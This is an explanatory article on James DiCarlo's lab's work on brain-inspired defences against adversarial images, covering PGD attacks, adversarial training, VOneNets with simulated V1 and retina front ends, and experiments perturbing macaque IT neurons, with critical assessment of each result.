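# James DiCarlo's lab on brain-inspired adversarial robustness in neural networks

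## What are adversarial images, and why look to the brain for a defence?

An adversarial image is a photograph with a small change to its pixels, computed to make an image classifier (a neural network that has learned to name the object in a photograph) mislabel it, while a person still recognises the object. *Neuroscientists find a way to make object-recognition models perform better* (MIT News, 2020) gives the example of a cat classified as a tree. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a chihuahua that ResNet-50, a widely used network, confidently labels a microwave after a change too small to see.

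According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial images in 2013, and one of them coined the name "adversarial examples". Bigger models have not solved the problem. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that slightly altered pictures still fool the leading systems that handle both images and text.

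Engineers see adversarial images as a security problem. They also worry neuroscientists, because some of the networks they fool are the best working models of how primates recognise objects, and a model of human vision that mistakes a chihuahua for a microwave is flawed. James DiCarlo is a professor of systems and computational neuroscience at MIT, where he headed the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences for nearly nine years and now directs the Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence, according to Stony Brook University's *AI-derived Mechanisms of Human Vision* (2026) and the University of Chicago's profile *James DiCarlo*. He aims to understand the brain mechanisms behind human visual intelligence in enough detail to rebuild them, and since 2020 his laboratory has studied whether copying those mechanisms also stops adversarial images from fooling networks.

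### How to compute an adversarial image

These classifiers usually take in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image amounts to a list of 150,528 numbers, which by convention run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length. The attacker adds it to the first, having chosen it to make the network respond wrongly. (In experiments on the brain the term covers changes that make a neuron respond very differently.) The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways:

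$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, so an attacker can use an l2 budget to change a few pixels a lot or the whole picture slightly. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 4/255 in that norm lets every value change by up to four of the 255 steps between dark and bright in an ordinary image file.

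In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the network. Few real attackers do, but the assumption gives the worst case, which is what a test of a defence needs. With that knowledge the attacker can calculate the gradient: for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the network's error would grow if that value went up a little. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient over and over. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run it like this:

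1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move the values a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, go back to the nearest image that respects it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error stops growing.

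For an l-infinity budget, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where L is the error of a network with weights θ on an image with correct label y, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set S around the original x. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They took this as a sign that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

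That is a conjecture, and past failures in the field are reason for caution. NIST lists one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images and another that defeated thirteen published defences. Some defences had only made the gradient unusable. PGD needs the gradient to find adversarial images, so it fails against such defences even though the images still exist and a better attack could find them. A high score against PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has checked that the gradients were usable.

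### Adversarial training and its price

The defence with the best record is to train the network on the attack. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the error small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

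PGD approximates the inner maximum. The training program attacks the current network, trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats the process. DiCarlo's group calls the result a robustified network.

Adversarial training takes extra computing time. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained with three-step PGD, which requires three extra gradient calculations per image before the network learns from it. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images, took about as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.5 and still fell short of people.

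Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. On unaltered images, the robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy, 8.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary networks. Under attack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, their accuracy fell to 46.7%. The best of the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues scored 79.7% and 62.3%, respectively. More training data helps. *AdvXL*, the method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), beat the earlier l-infinity record on ImageNet by 11.4 points after training on the very large DataComp-1B collection.

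In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) from DiCarlo's lab also point out that adversarial training fits a network to the kind of attack it was trained on and leaves it weaker elsewhere. The network can even lose accuracy on common corruptions, which are noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts that degrade an image but aren't designed to fool a network. A defence built into the architecture might avoid the extra training and protect against more kinds of damage, which is much of the appeal of borrowing from biology.

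### One scale for the budgets

Calling a network "robust" means little without stating the budget, and budgets in this literature differ enormously. Converting l-infinity budgets to l2 puts them on one scale. The l2 change is largest when all 150,528 values in the image change by the full l-infinity allowance, and it then equals that allowance multiplied by about 388, the square root of 150,528. A budget of 4/255 therefore permits an l2 change of at most about 6.1.

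Three sets of experiments from DiCarlo's laboratory belong on this scale. Dapello and colleagues attacked artificial neural networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) perturbed the responses of neurons in monkeys (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*). Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested people (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*).

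| l2 size | Change per value if spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | l2 attacks on networks with a simulated visual cortex (Dapello and colleagues) |
| 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 6.6 | Images shown to monkeys (Guo and colleagues) |
| 1.73 | 1.1 | One pixel switched from black to white |
| 3 | 2 | A common budget for adversarial training (Gaziv and colleagues) |
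| 6.1 | 4 | The most that an l-infinity budget of 4/255 permits |
| 30 | 20 | Upper end of the tests on people (Gaziv and colleagues) |

The change in the top row, 0.6, is very small. Spread evenly, it comes to less than half a step per value, so it would vanish when the picture was saved as an ordinary image file. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people had to say whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. At a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues describe the changes in an earlier primate study, between 21.4 and 43, as clearly visible. Even so, Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of up to 30 leave people's judgement of the category intact.

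The conversion works in only one direction. A network that withstands every l-infinity change of 4/255 may not withstand every l2 change of 6.1, because an l2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

### The visual system as a model to copy

One reason to look to the brain is that adversarial images, by definition, do not fool people, so at least one visual system seems to have solved the problem. Mineault and colleagues explain the difference between people and networks in terms of robust and non-robust features. Both kinds of feature predict the right label on ordinary photographs, but the non-robust ones stop doing so after a slight change to the image. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and non-robust features far outnumber robust ones, so networks come to rely on them. On this view, evolution has already done the long search for a visual system that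 relies more on robust features.

The relevant part of the brain is the ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition in primates. It begins at the back of the head with the primary visual cortex (V1), whose neurons respond to local edges and textures. It ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose neurons carry the information needed to tell kinds of objects apart. Guo and colleagues treat IT as the rough counterpart of a network's second-to-last layer, just before the layer that picks the label.

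Researchers usually measure how well a network copies the ventral stream by its neural predictivity. They show the same images to an animal and to the network, and record the animal's neurons and the activity of the network's internal units. They then fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the units' activity, and test it on images left out of the fit. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the regression predicts. DiCarlo's laboratory reported in 2013 that some object-recognition networks predicted neurons in the primate brain much better than earlier models did. MIT News notes that the fit was still imperfect, particularly at early stages such as V1.

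### Thirty networks and 102 neurons

The work on robustness began when Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet, before they built anything. Three were ResNet-50 networks that had also had adversarial training, and the other 27 included well-known designs such as AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet. The researchers computed two numbers for each network.

The first number was V1 predictivity, measured on the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of naturalistic textures and noise. The team split the images into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine and tested it on the tenth, in rotation. The second number was accuracy under weak white-box attack, averaged over three versions of PGD: an l-infinity budget of 1/1020, an l2 budget of 0.15, and a budget of 40 in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The team kept the attacks weak because stronger ones push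 the accuracy of networks without adversarial training towards zero, leaving no differences to explain.

Networks that predicted V1 better were also more accurate under attack, with a correlation of r = 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks, which lost little accuracy under attack, predicted V1 better than any of the other 27. Without those three, the correlation was 0.73, which still accounts for about half of the variation in attacked accuracy. Differences in general classification ability don't explain the relationship, because dividing each network's attacked accuracy by its accuracy on clean images raised the correlation to 0.94. With attacks four times as strong, the correlation was 0.82, but the 27 ordinary networks then differed much less from one another, so this figure probably depends a good deal on the gap between them and the other three.

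This correlation is strong enough that someone could guess fairly well which of two networks from such a pool is more robust, but it doesn't show why. A V1-like early stage might make a network robust. But robustness could equally make a network more V1-like, since the adversarially trained networks matched V1 best even though that training uses no neural data. Or a third property, such as a preference for coarse patterns over fine ones, might produce both. The sample is also less varied than the number 30 suggests, since many of the networks are variants of a few designs and all of them learned from ImageNet.

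V1 predictivity is also an imperfect measure, because it tests a network on textures and noise. A network can match V1 well on those images but not on slightly perturbed photographs. Dapello and colleagues later built networks with a simulated V1, and the versions with and without simulated neural noise predicted V1 about equally well but differed markedly in robustness. Reznik and colleagues urge similar care in comparing robustified networks with people. In their account, images designed on such a network can sway human viewers because the two systems partly correspond, which does not require their category boundaries to be the same.

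Only an intervention can separate these explanations, so the team went on to build a hand-designed V1 into networks. Explaining the programme in 2020, DiCarlo told MIT News that a good hypothesis about how the visual system works has to match both the brain's neural activity and its "remarkable robustness". This is a sound standard for neuroscience, since a model that fails where the brain succeeds is incomplete however well it predicts neurons. DiCarlo also claimed that meeting the standard leads directly to better engineering, but that depends on where in the brain the robustness arises. At the time, nobody had measured how individual neurons high in the ventral stream respond to perturbations computed to change their responses. Guo and colleagues did so in 2022 and found that IT neurons were about as easy to perturb as the units of networks that had been made robust.

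## Does a simulated V1 at the front of a network make it robust?

To test whether a V1-like early stage makes a network robust, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of layers in three image classifiers with a fixed simulation of V1. The classifiers were ResNet50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the ventral stream. They called the simulation the VOneBlock and the resulting networks VOneNets. They trained the layers behind the VOneBlock on ImageNet in the ordinary way, without adversarial training.

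### From pixels to noisy spikes

The VOneBlock starts with a bank of 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges, and its output is large where the image contains an edge or texture with the same orientation and stripe width. Neuroscientists had already measured which orientations, stripe widths and patch sizes V1 neurons respond to most strongly, so the team drew each filter's settings at random from those distributions. Training does not change these settings. Each filter works on one of the three colour channels and produces a 56 by 56 map of outputs covering the image.

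The block then applies one of two nonlinearities to each channel. Half of the channels (256) imitate simple cells, V1 neurons that respond only when a stripe falls in the right position. For these, the block keeps positive outputs and sets negative ones to zero. The other 256 imitate complex cells, which respond to the right kind of stripe wherever it falls within their patch. For these, the block applies two copies of the filter, shifted a quarter of a stripe cycle apart, and combines their squared outputs. When a stripe falls where one copy gives no output, the other copy's output is large.

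The last stage adds noise. A real neuron fires a different number of spikes (electrical pulses) each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. If z is a channel's output so far, the noisy response r is

$$r = \mu + \sqrt{\mu}\,\xi, \qquad \mu = az + b, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The constants a and b rescale the outputs to match V1 neurons, which fire an average of 0.324 spikes in a 25-millisecond window in response to an image and 0.073 at rest. For a unit with a mean of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The network can still recognise objects because the block has about 1.6 million units and later layers pool many of them. Averaging 100 units with that mean would cut the noise to about 0.06. The noise stays on during and after training.

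This hand-built model explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any of the 27 networks without adversarial training. Its score was in the middle of the range for the three networks with adversarial training.

### Attacking a noisy network fairly

A noisy network gives PGD a different gradient every time, so an attack that doesn't account for the noise can fail for that reason alone. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues treated the random draw ξ as another number in the calculation, as in the formula above, so that the gradient passes through the noise to the pixels. They also computed the gradient ten times at each PGD step, with fresh noise each time, and moved in the average direction.

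They then checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that accuracy fell to 0% as the budget grew, as it should if the gradients carry useful information. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) found further support in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, where raising the number of gradient samples from 10 to 64 lowered accuracy only marginally. Marques was joint first author of the 2020 study, so this isn't a fully independent check.

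Even careful tests can overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a different front end, also fully differentiable. ImageNet classifiers with this front end kept about 63% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, but a version of PGD that used an approximate gradient reduced their accuracy to 0%.

### A lead on the average only

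The main comparison covered four versions of ResNet50. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained adversarially with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The third was trained on images with specially chosen noise and on photographs redrawn in other styles, which was then the best method against common corruptions. The fourth was VOneResNet50. The white-box score is an average over six PGD attacks, with l-infinity budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, l2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, and l1 budgets of 40 and 160.

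| Version of ResNet50 | White-box attacks (%) | Common corruptions (%) | Average of the two (%) | Unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.4 | 38.8 | 27.6 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 62.4 |
| Noise and style training | 17.3 | 52.6 | 34.9 | 74.1 |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 71.7 |

The rise in accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1% is a big improvement for a network that was never trained on attacks, and the VOneNet versions of AlexNet and CORnet-S improved substantially too. But VOneResNet50 outperforms the other defences only when accuracy on attacks and corruptions is averaged. Adversarial training is 1.2 points ahead on attacks, and noise and style training is 12.6 points ahead on corruptions. VOneResNet50 has the highest average because adversarial training does poorly on corruptions, and noise and style training does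 poorly on attacks. It could therefore be useful to someone who wants some protection against both, although the simulated V1 improved accuracy on corruptions by only 1.2 points, and nearly all of its 18-point gain on the average comes from attacks.

Those attacks were also weak, with l-infinity budgets 4 and 16 times smaller than the one used in adversarial training. Compared with accuracy on unaltered images, the adversarially trained network lost about 10 points and VOneResNet50 lost about 21. The two had similar accuracy under attack mainly because adversarial training had already reduced accuracy on unaltered images so much.

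### Most of the protection depends on the noise

The team then changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points relative to the full VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
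| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneResNet50 is about 20.5% accurate under attack, only four points better than the ordinary network. It also does slightly better on corrupted and unaltered images. Most of the protection therefore requires noise, but noise alone isn't enough. When the team added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, they got less than half of the VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions. V1-like filters and noise improve robustness more in combination than they do separately.

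In another experiment, the noise was on during training but off during the attack, and more than half of the gain under attack remained. This is the best evidence that the VOneNet doesn't just confuse the attacker, because the gradient is exact when the noise is off. Training with noise evidently makes the later layers learn features that are less sensitive to small changes.

The ablations also weaken the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness that prompted the project. Dapello and colleagues admit that the noise barely changes how well a VOneNet predicts V1, yet it raises accuracy under attack by 30 points, so V1 predictivity does not account for most of what makes a VOneNet robust. Drawing the filter settings evenly made the block less like V1 but did not measurably reduce accuracy under attack. A defender of the brain-inspired approach can fairly reply that noise is a real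 property of V1 neurons, so removing it makes the model less brain-like in a way that V1 predictivity does not capture. But that does not settle whether the noise has to resemble a neuron's to improve robustness.

### How noise protects a network

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) examined how the VOneBlock's noise affects robustness. Because of the noise, one image produces a cloud of possible responses, and a small adversarial change shifts the cloud by less than its width. For each of ten images, the team collected 5,000 noisy responses to the original and 5,000 to attacked versions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. As attacks grew stronger, the sets overlapped less and the network's accuracy fell.

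This protection has to fail against a strong enough attack, because small shifts across many units add up while independent noise partly cancels out. Suppose an attack shifts one unit's mean response by 0.05. That shift is practically undetectable against noise of 0.57. But if the attack shifts 1,000 such units by 0.05 each, a later layer that adds them up receives a total shift of 50 against total noise of only about 18. An attacker with a larger budget can shift more units further.

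Adversarial training protects a network by a different mechanism. The team tracked perturbed versions of one photograph, all within 8/255 of the original, through the layers of each network. In the adversarially trained network, the responses to these images stayed close together at every layer. In the VOneNet they spread out, as in an ordinary network, and the protection came from their overlap with the responses to clean images. More noise increases that overlap but also makes object categories harder to tell apart. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell as the noise increased, and accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

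Two further results suggest that the noise doesn't need to closely resemble neural noise. Replacing VOneResNet50's noise with Gaussian noise that had the same average size but didn't grow with the response made the network only marginally less robust. The team also added Gaussian noise to a simulated cochlea at the front of a speech recogniser, which had no simulated V1, and the network became almost as resistant to adversarial sounds as one with adversarial training.

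### Wavelets and standard budgets

The sharpest criticism came from Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They asked whether VOneNets withstand attacks of the usual strength, and whether a front end needs monkey data. They instead used the wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical procedure that passes an image through ripple-shaped filters at several scales. Wavelets are closely related to Gabor filters, but nobody fitted this transform to neurons. Su and Kempe tuned only the amount of Gaussian noise they added after it. They tested on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and averaged ten gradients at each PGD step, as in the 2020 study.

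| Network | Unaltered images (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1, neural noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Wavelets, plain noise of 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets, plain noise of 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| No special front end, adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Wavelets with plain noise had nearly the same accuracy as the simulated V1 on unaltered images, but more than twice its accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training did better than both.

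For the noisy networks, the PGD scores are more reliable than the AutoAttack scores, which seem to contradict the finding above by putting both noisy front ends ahead of adversarial training. AutoAttack left the noisy networks with higher accuracy than PGD did, so it was the weaker test. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found the same pattern in another noisy defence and traced it to how AutoAttack picks its images. AutoAttack counts an image as a success if the network misclassifies it once. A noisy network sometimes errs by chance, so AutoAttack can keep an image that the network usually classifies correctly.

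Su and Kempe also replaced the neural noise in the V1 model with plain Gaussian noise, and accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero. They concluded that the neural form seems indispensable, but the 2021 study matched the average amounts of noise and found little difference. The results probably conflict because Su and Kempe compared different amounts. By their formula and constants (a = 0.35, b = 0.07), the neural noise has a standard deviation of at least √0.07/0.35, or about 0.76, on the scale of the filter outputs, while the strongest plain noise they tried in the V1 model was 0.35.

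Their result could also have been specific to the test's setting. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, whereas the VOneBlock was originally built for ImageNet pictures. The network behind it had just three convolutional layers, including the one the front end replaced, and it misclassified about four images in ten even without an attack.

On ImageNet, however, the simulated V1 fails at standard budgets too. Piper and colleagues attacked a slightly updated VOneResNet50 with PGD. It classified 62.6% of images correctly at 1/1020, the smallest budget in the original study, 30.4% at 1/255, and 1.2% at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget today. Of the adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, the best two classify just over 60% of images correctly at 4/255 under AutoAttack, and ResNet-101, whose architecture is closer to ResNet50's, classifies 42.2% correctly. Training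 against exactly this budget helps these networks, but the gap is still too wide for the VOneNet to be a substitute for adversarial training.

### Better-matched filters and a simulated retina

The case for copying V1 closely is stronger for common corruptions. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared V1-matched filter settings with evenly drawn ones in a VOneNet based on ResNet18. They removed the network's noise and trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel images in 200 categories. The matched version was more accurate on all 15 types of corruption. Its average accuracy across them was 23.9%, against 21.8% for the evenly drawn version and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet18.

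Evenly drawn settings include many filters that combine very fine stripes with a very small patch. The V1-matched version has almost none of these, and its later layers relied more on larger filters with somewhat coarser stripes. Matching V1 therefore helps, by about two points. The word "necessary" in the title overstates the result, because beating one alternative set of filters doesn't rule out the others. The study included no adversarial attacks, so it doesn't test the earlier finding that evenly drawn filters were just as good against them.

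*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the simulation to the stages before V1, with a front end that imitates the retina and the relay station between it and the cortex. The front end adjusts for overall brightness, responds to differences between a spot and its surroundings, and evens out contrast in some channels. Networks with this front end alone are called RetinaNets, and those that add a VOneBlock behind it are called EVNets. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, the ResNet18 versions of RetinaNet and EVNet improved on the ordinary network by a relative 12.7% and 18.1%, compared with 10.3% for a VOneNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. This study, too, tested robustness only to corruptions.

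In the 2025 version, Piper and colleagues moved to full ImageNet, added noise to the retinal stage and tested adversarial attacks. Their EVNet, based on ResNet50, classified 38.8% of images correctly under attacks of size 1/255, about eight points more than the updated VOneNet, but only 3.0% at 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 70.4%, five points below an ordinary ResNet50. The EVNet matched V1 neurons better than the VOneNet did in properties such as the size of the area they respond to, but it predicted their individual responses slightly less well.

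These front ends also combine well with other training methods. An ordinary ResNet50 trained with PRIME, which randomly transforms the training images, scored 52.6% on corrupted images but only 14.3% averaged over twelve attacks of widely varying strength. Training with a VOneBlock in front raised these scores to 53.4% and 28.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two points, to 74.0%. The combination is useful for someone who is mainly concerned with corruptions and wants protection against very small attacks with little extra computation.

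Surprisingly, the EVNet kept nearly all of its protection when the team removed the VOneBlock, leaving a noisy simulated retina with no simulated V1 behind it. Average accuracy over six weak attacks fell from 53.8% to 51.8%, still above the 50.5% of a network with a VOneBlock and no retina. Accuracy on corrupted and unaltered images rose by about one percentage point.

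## Are the brain's own neurons robust to adversarial images?

The VOneBlock and the simulated retina copy only the early stages of vision. Guo and colleagues tested whether neurons at the last stage, IT, are robust by attacking them with perturbations about as small as those used against networks. They then compared the neurons with units near the end of artificial networks.

### Attacking neurons through a model

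The team recorded from 21 sites in IT. A site is the tissue around one electrode, where several neurons contribute to the signal. Its sensitivity for an image x is the largest change in its response r that any perturbation within the budget can produce:

$$s_i(x,\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|$$

Guo and colleagues took the shift in a site's response caused by the worst perturbation, averaged it over many images, and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. A score of 1 means the worst perturbation shifts the response by one standard deviation on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, comparable with network units, whose outputs have an arbitrary scale.

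Nobody can compute the gradient that PGD would need for a monkey's brain, so the team attacked a model of the brain and improved the model as they went:

1. Take a ResNet50 robustified with an l2 budget of 2, and add a layer that predicts the responses of the 21 sites from the network's internal units.
2. Run PGD on this model to find, for each site and image, the perturbation that should raise or lower the site's response the most.
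3. Show the original and perturbed images to a monkey for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appears.
4. Refit the whole model to the recorded responses, and start again the next day with new images.

The added layer began with random weights, so the first day's attacks were little better than guesses. The loop ran for six days, and the measured effect of a change with an l2 norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

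This procedure gives only a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity, because the best perturbation for the model isn't quite the best one for the neurons. A more accurate model would produce a stronger perturbation. Neurons are also noisy, so even a useless perturbation seems to change their responses a little. To correct for this, the researchers used the previous day's model to predict the direction of each change, and subtracted any change that went the other way. They tested network units with a true white-box attack, using the best of 100 runs from random starting points. Both the conservative scoring of neurons and the white-box attack on network units make the neurons look more robust in comparison.

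### About as sensitive as robustified networks

In an ordinary ResNet50, the attacks shifted units in the second-to-last layer by more than ten times their normal spread. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the usual view that brains are more robust than networks. But units in two networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound, so better attacks on the same sites could only raise it.

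All 21 sites responded more strongly as the perturbation budget rose from 1 to 10, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual sites. At three sites, the team tested 100 starting images in more detail and successfully perturbed most of them. Random noise and blending towards another picture had much smaller effects at the same budgets, which helps to explain why neuroscientists had not noticed this sensitivity before.

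Perturbations could also override a site's preference for certain kinds of object. For 17 sites, the team perturbed images from the category that drew the weakest response, such as dogs, to raise that response. According to a caption in the paper, an l2 change of 4.0 was enough, on average, to match the response to the site's preferred category. The caption gives 2.5 for one sample site, but the main text gives slightly over 2.5 as the average. At a budget of 10, the perturbed images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred categories. Yet these images usually didn't look like the preferred category. A label such as "face neuron" may therefore fit a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs but not to slightly altered ones.

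People scored near chance (51%) at detecting changes of size 1, but they got 97.4% of the trials with two plainly different pictures right, so inattention doesn't explain the low score. This shows that IT neurons respond to changes that people can barely see, if at all. The most dramatic effects needed changes of size 4 to 10, and Guo and colleagues give no detection rates for those, so the result doesn't show that people miss them too.

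### Why earlier attacks failed

An earlier study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), had suggested the opposite. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues altered pictures of human faces to make face-selective IT neurons in two monkeys respond as if to monkey faces. Attacks built for a group of 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the neurons, or on people asked to say which kind of face they saw. Even the best method needed a mean squared pixel change of 750 to fool people half the time, compared with 2.1 for the networks. The change needed for people was about 19 times as large in l2 terms.

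Attacks on a model fitted to 22 face neurons worked better. With the largest image changes allowed, a classifier trained on the monkeys' neural responses classified 19% of the human faces altered by one version of the attack as monkey faces. People shown images made with the same method chose "monkey" 64% of the time.

The neurons in this study resisted attacks with budgets (21.4 to 43) far above Guo and colleagues' own, but those attacks were much weaker. Yuan and colleagues fitted an ordinary network once, to responses to about 1,000 unaltered pictures, and found that models fitted this way predicted responses to altered pictures poorly. Guo and colleagues started from a robustified network and kept refitting it to responses to the attacks themselves, eventually with about 100,000 samples. The failure of attacks built for ordinary networks shows that those networks and primates are sensitive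 to different patterns, but it is weak evidence that the neurons are robust, for the same reason that a failed PGD attack is weak evidence that a noisy network is robust.

The two studies also had different goals. Guo and colleagues tried to change the response of one site at a time, while Yuan and colleagues tried to shift the responses of a whole group of neurons from one category to another, which may be much harder.

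### From one neuron to a decision

Guo and colleagues describe their result as an apparent paradox, because primate vision seems robust, yet its neurons are easy to perturb. They suggest that object recognition may be less robust than it seems, and that nobody has attacked it well enough to show this. Alternatively, the IT population as a whole, or a later area that reads it, may correct the errors.

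In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied that there is no paradox. They argue that one would arise only if IT coded object category sparsely, with a few neurons signaling each category, so that altering those neurons' responses would mislead the animal. They assume that the monkey was not fooled and conclude that the information must be distributed across many neurons in IT. They also argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, so no conclusion about primate perception as a whole follows from the recordings.

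A simple calculation shows how sensitive neurons could make up a robust system. Suppose a later area relies on the average response of N neurons. For small changes, each neuron i has a gradient g_i, the pattern of pixel changes that raises its response fastest. If all the gradients have the same length g, an l2 budget of ε can shift any single neuron by εg. The largest possible shift in the average is

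$$\epsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\Big\|_2 ,$$

which equals εg if the gradients all point the same way, but only εg/√N if they are at right angles to one another. With 1,000 neurons of the second kind, the average would be about 32 times harder to shift than any one neuron. The reverse can happen too, because small shifts in many neurons can add up to a wrong decision.

Lonnqvist and colleagues are therefore right that single-neuron sensitivity doesn't settle how robust the whole system is, but saying it shows "nothing" goes too far. Among the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, the robustified ones had less sensitive units and resisted attacks better overall. Three networks with closely related designs can't establish a rule, but they make unit sensitivity a reasonable but rough clue to overall robustness. The assumption that the monkey wasn't fooled is also untested,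 because the monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen.

### Steering several sites at once

Later work from DiCarlo's lab moved from single sites to small populations. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues ran six two-day experiments on three monkeys. On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robustified network to these responses and used it to compute changes to new photographs. They showed the monkey the changed photographs the next day. Some changes were meant to raise activity at one site without affecting the rest, and others to raise activity at a chosen combination of sites.

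For the combinations, the images shifted activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, and a site's whole normal range spans about four. Unintended shifts were about 2.6 times smaller. In one demonstration, the team reproduced the MIT logo as a pattern of activity across six sites, one column at a time. The effects were smaller than the network predicted, so it is still an imperfect model of IT.

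These results show the sensitivity in coordinated patterns as well as single sites, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of individual neurons. But ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT, and Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether the monkeys recognised objects any differently. They judged the changes "nearly imperceptible" by eye, and the paper gives no pixel budget for comparison with other attacks.

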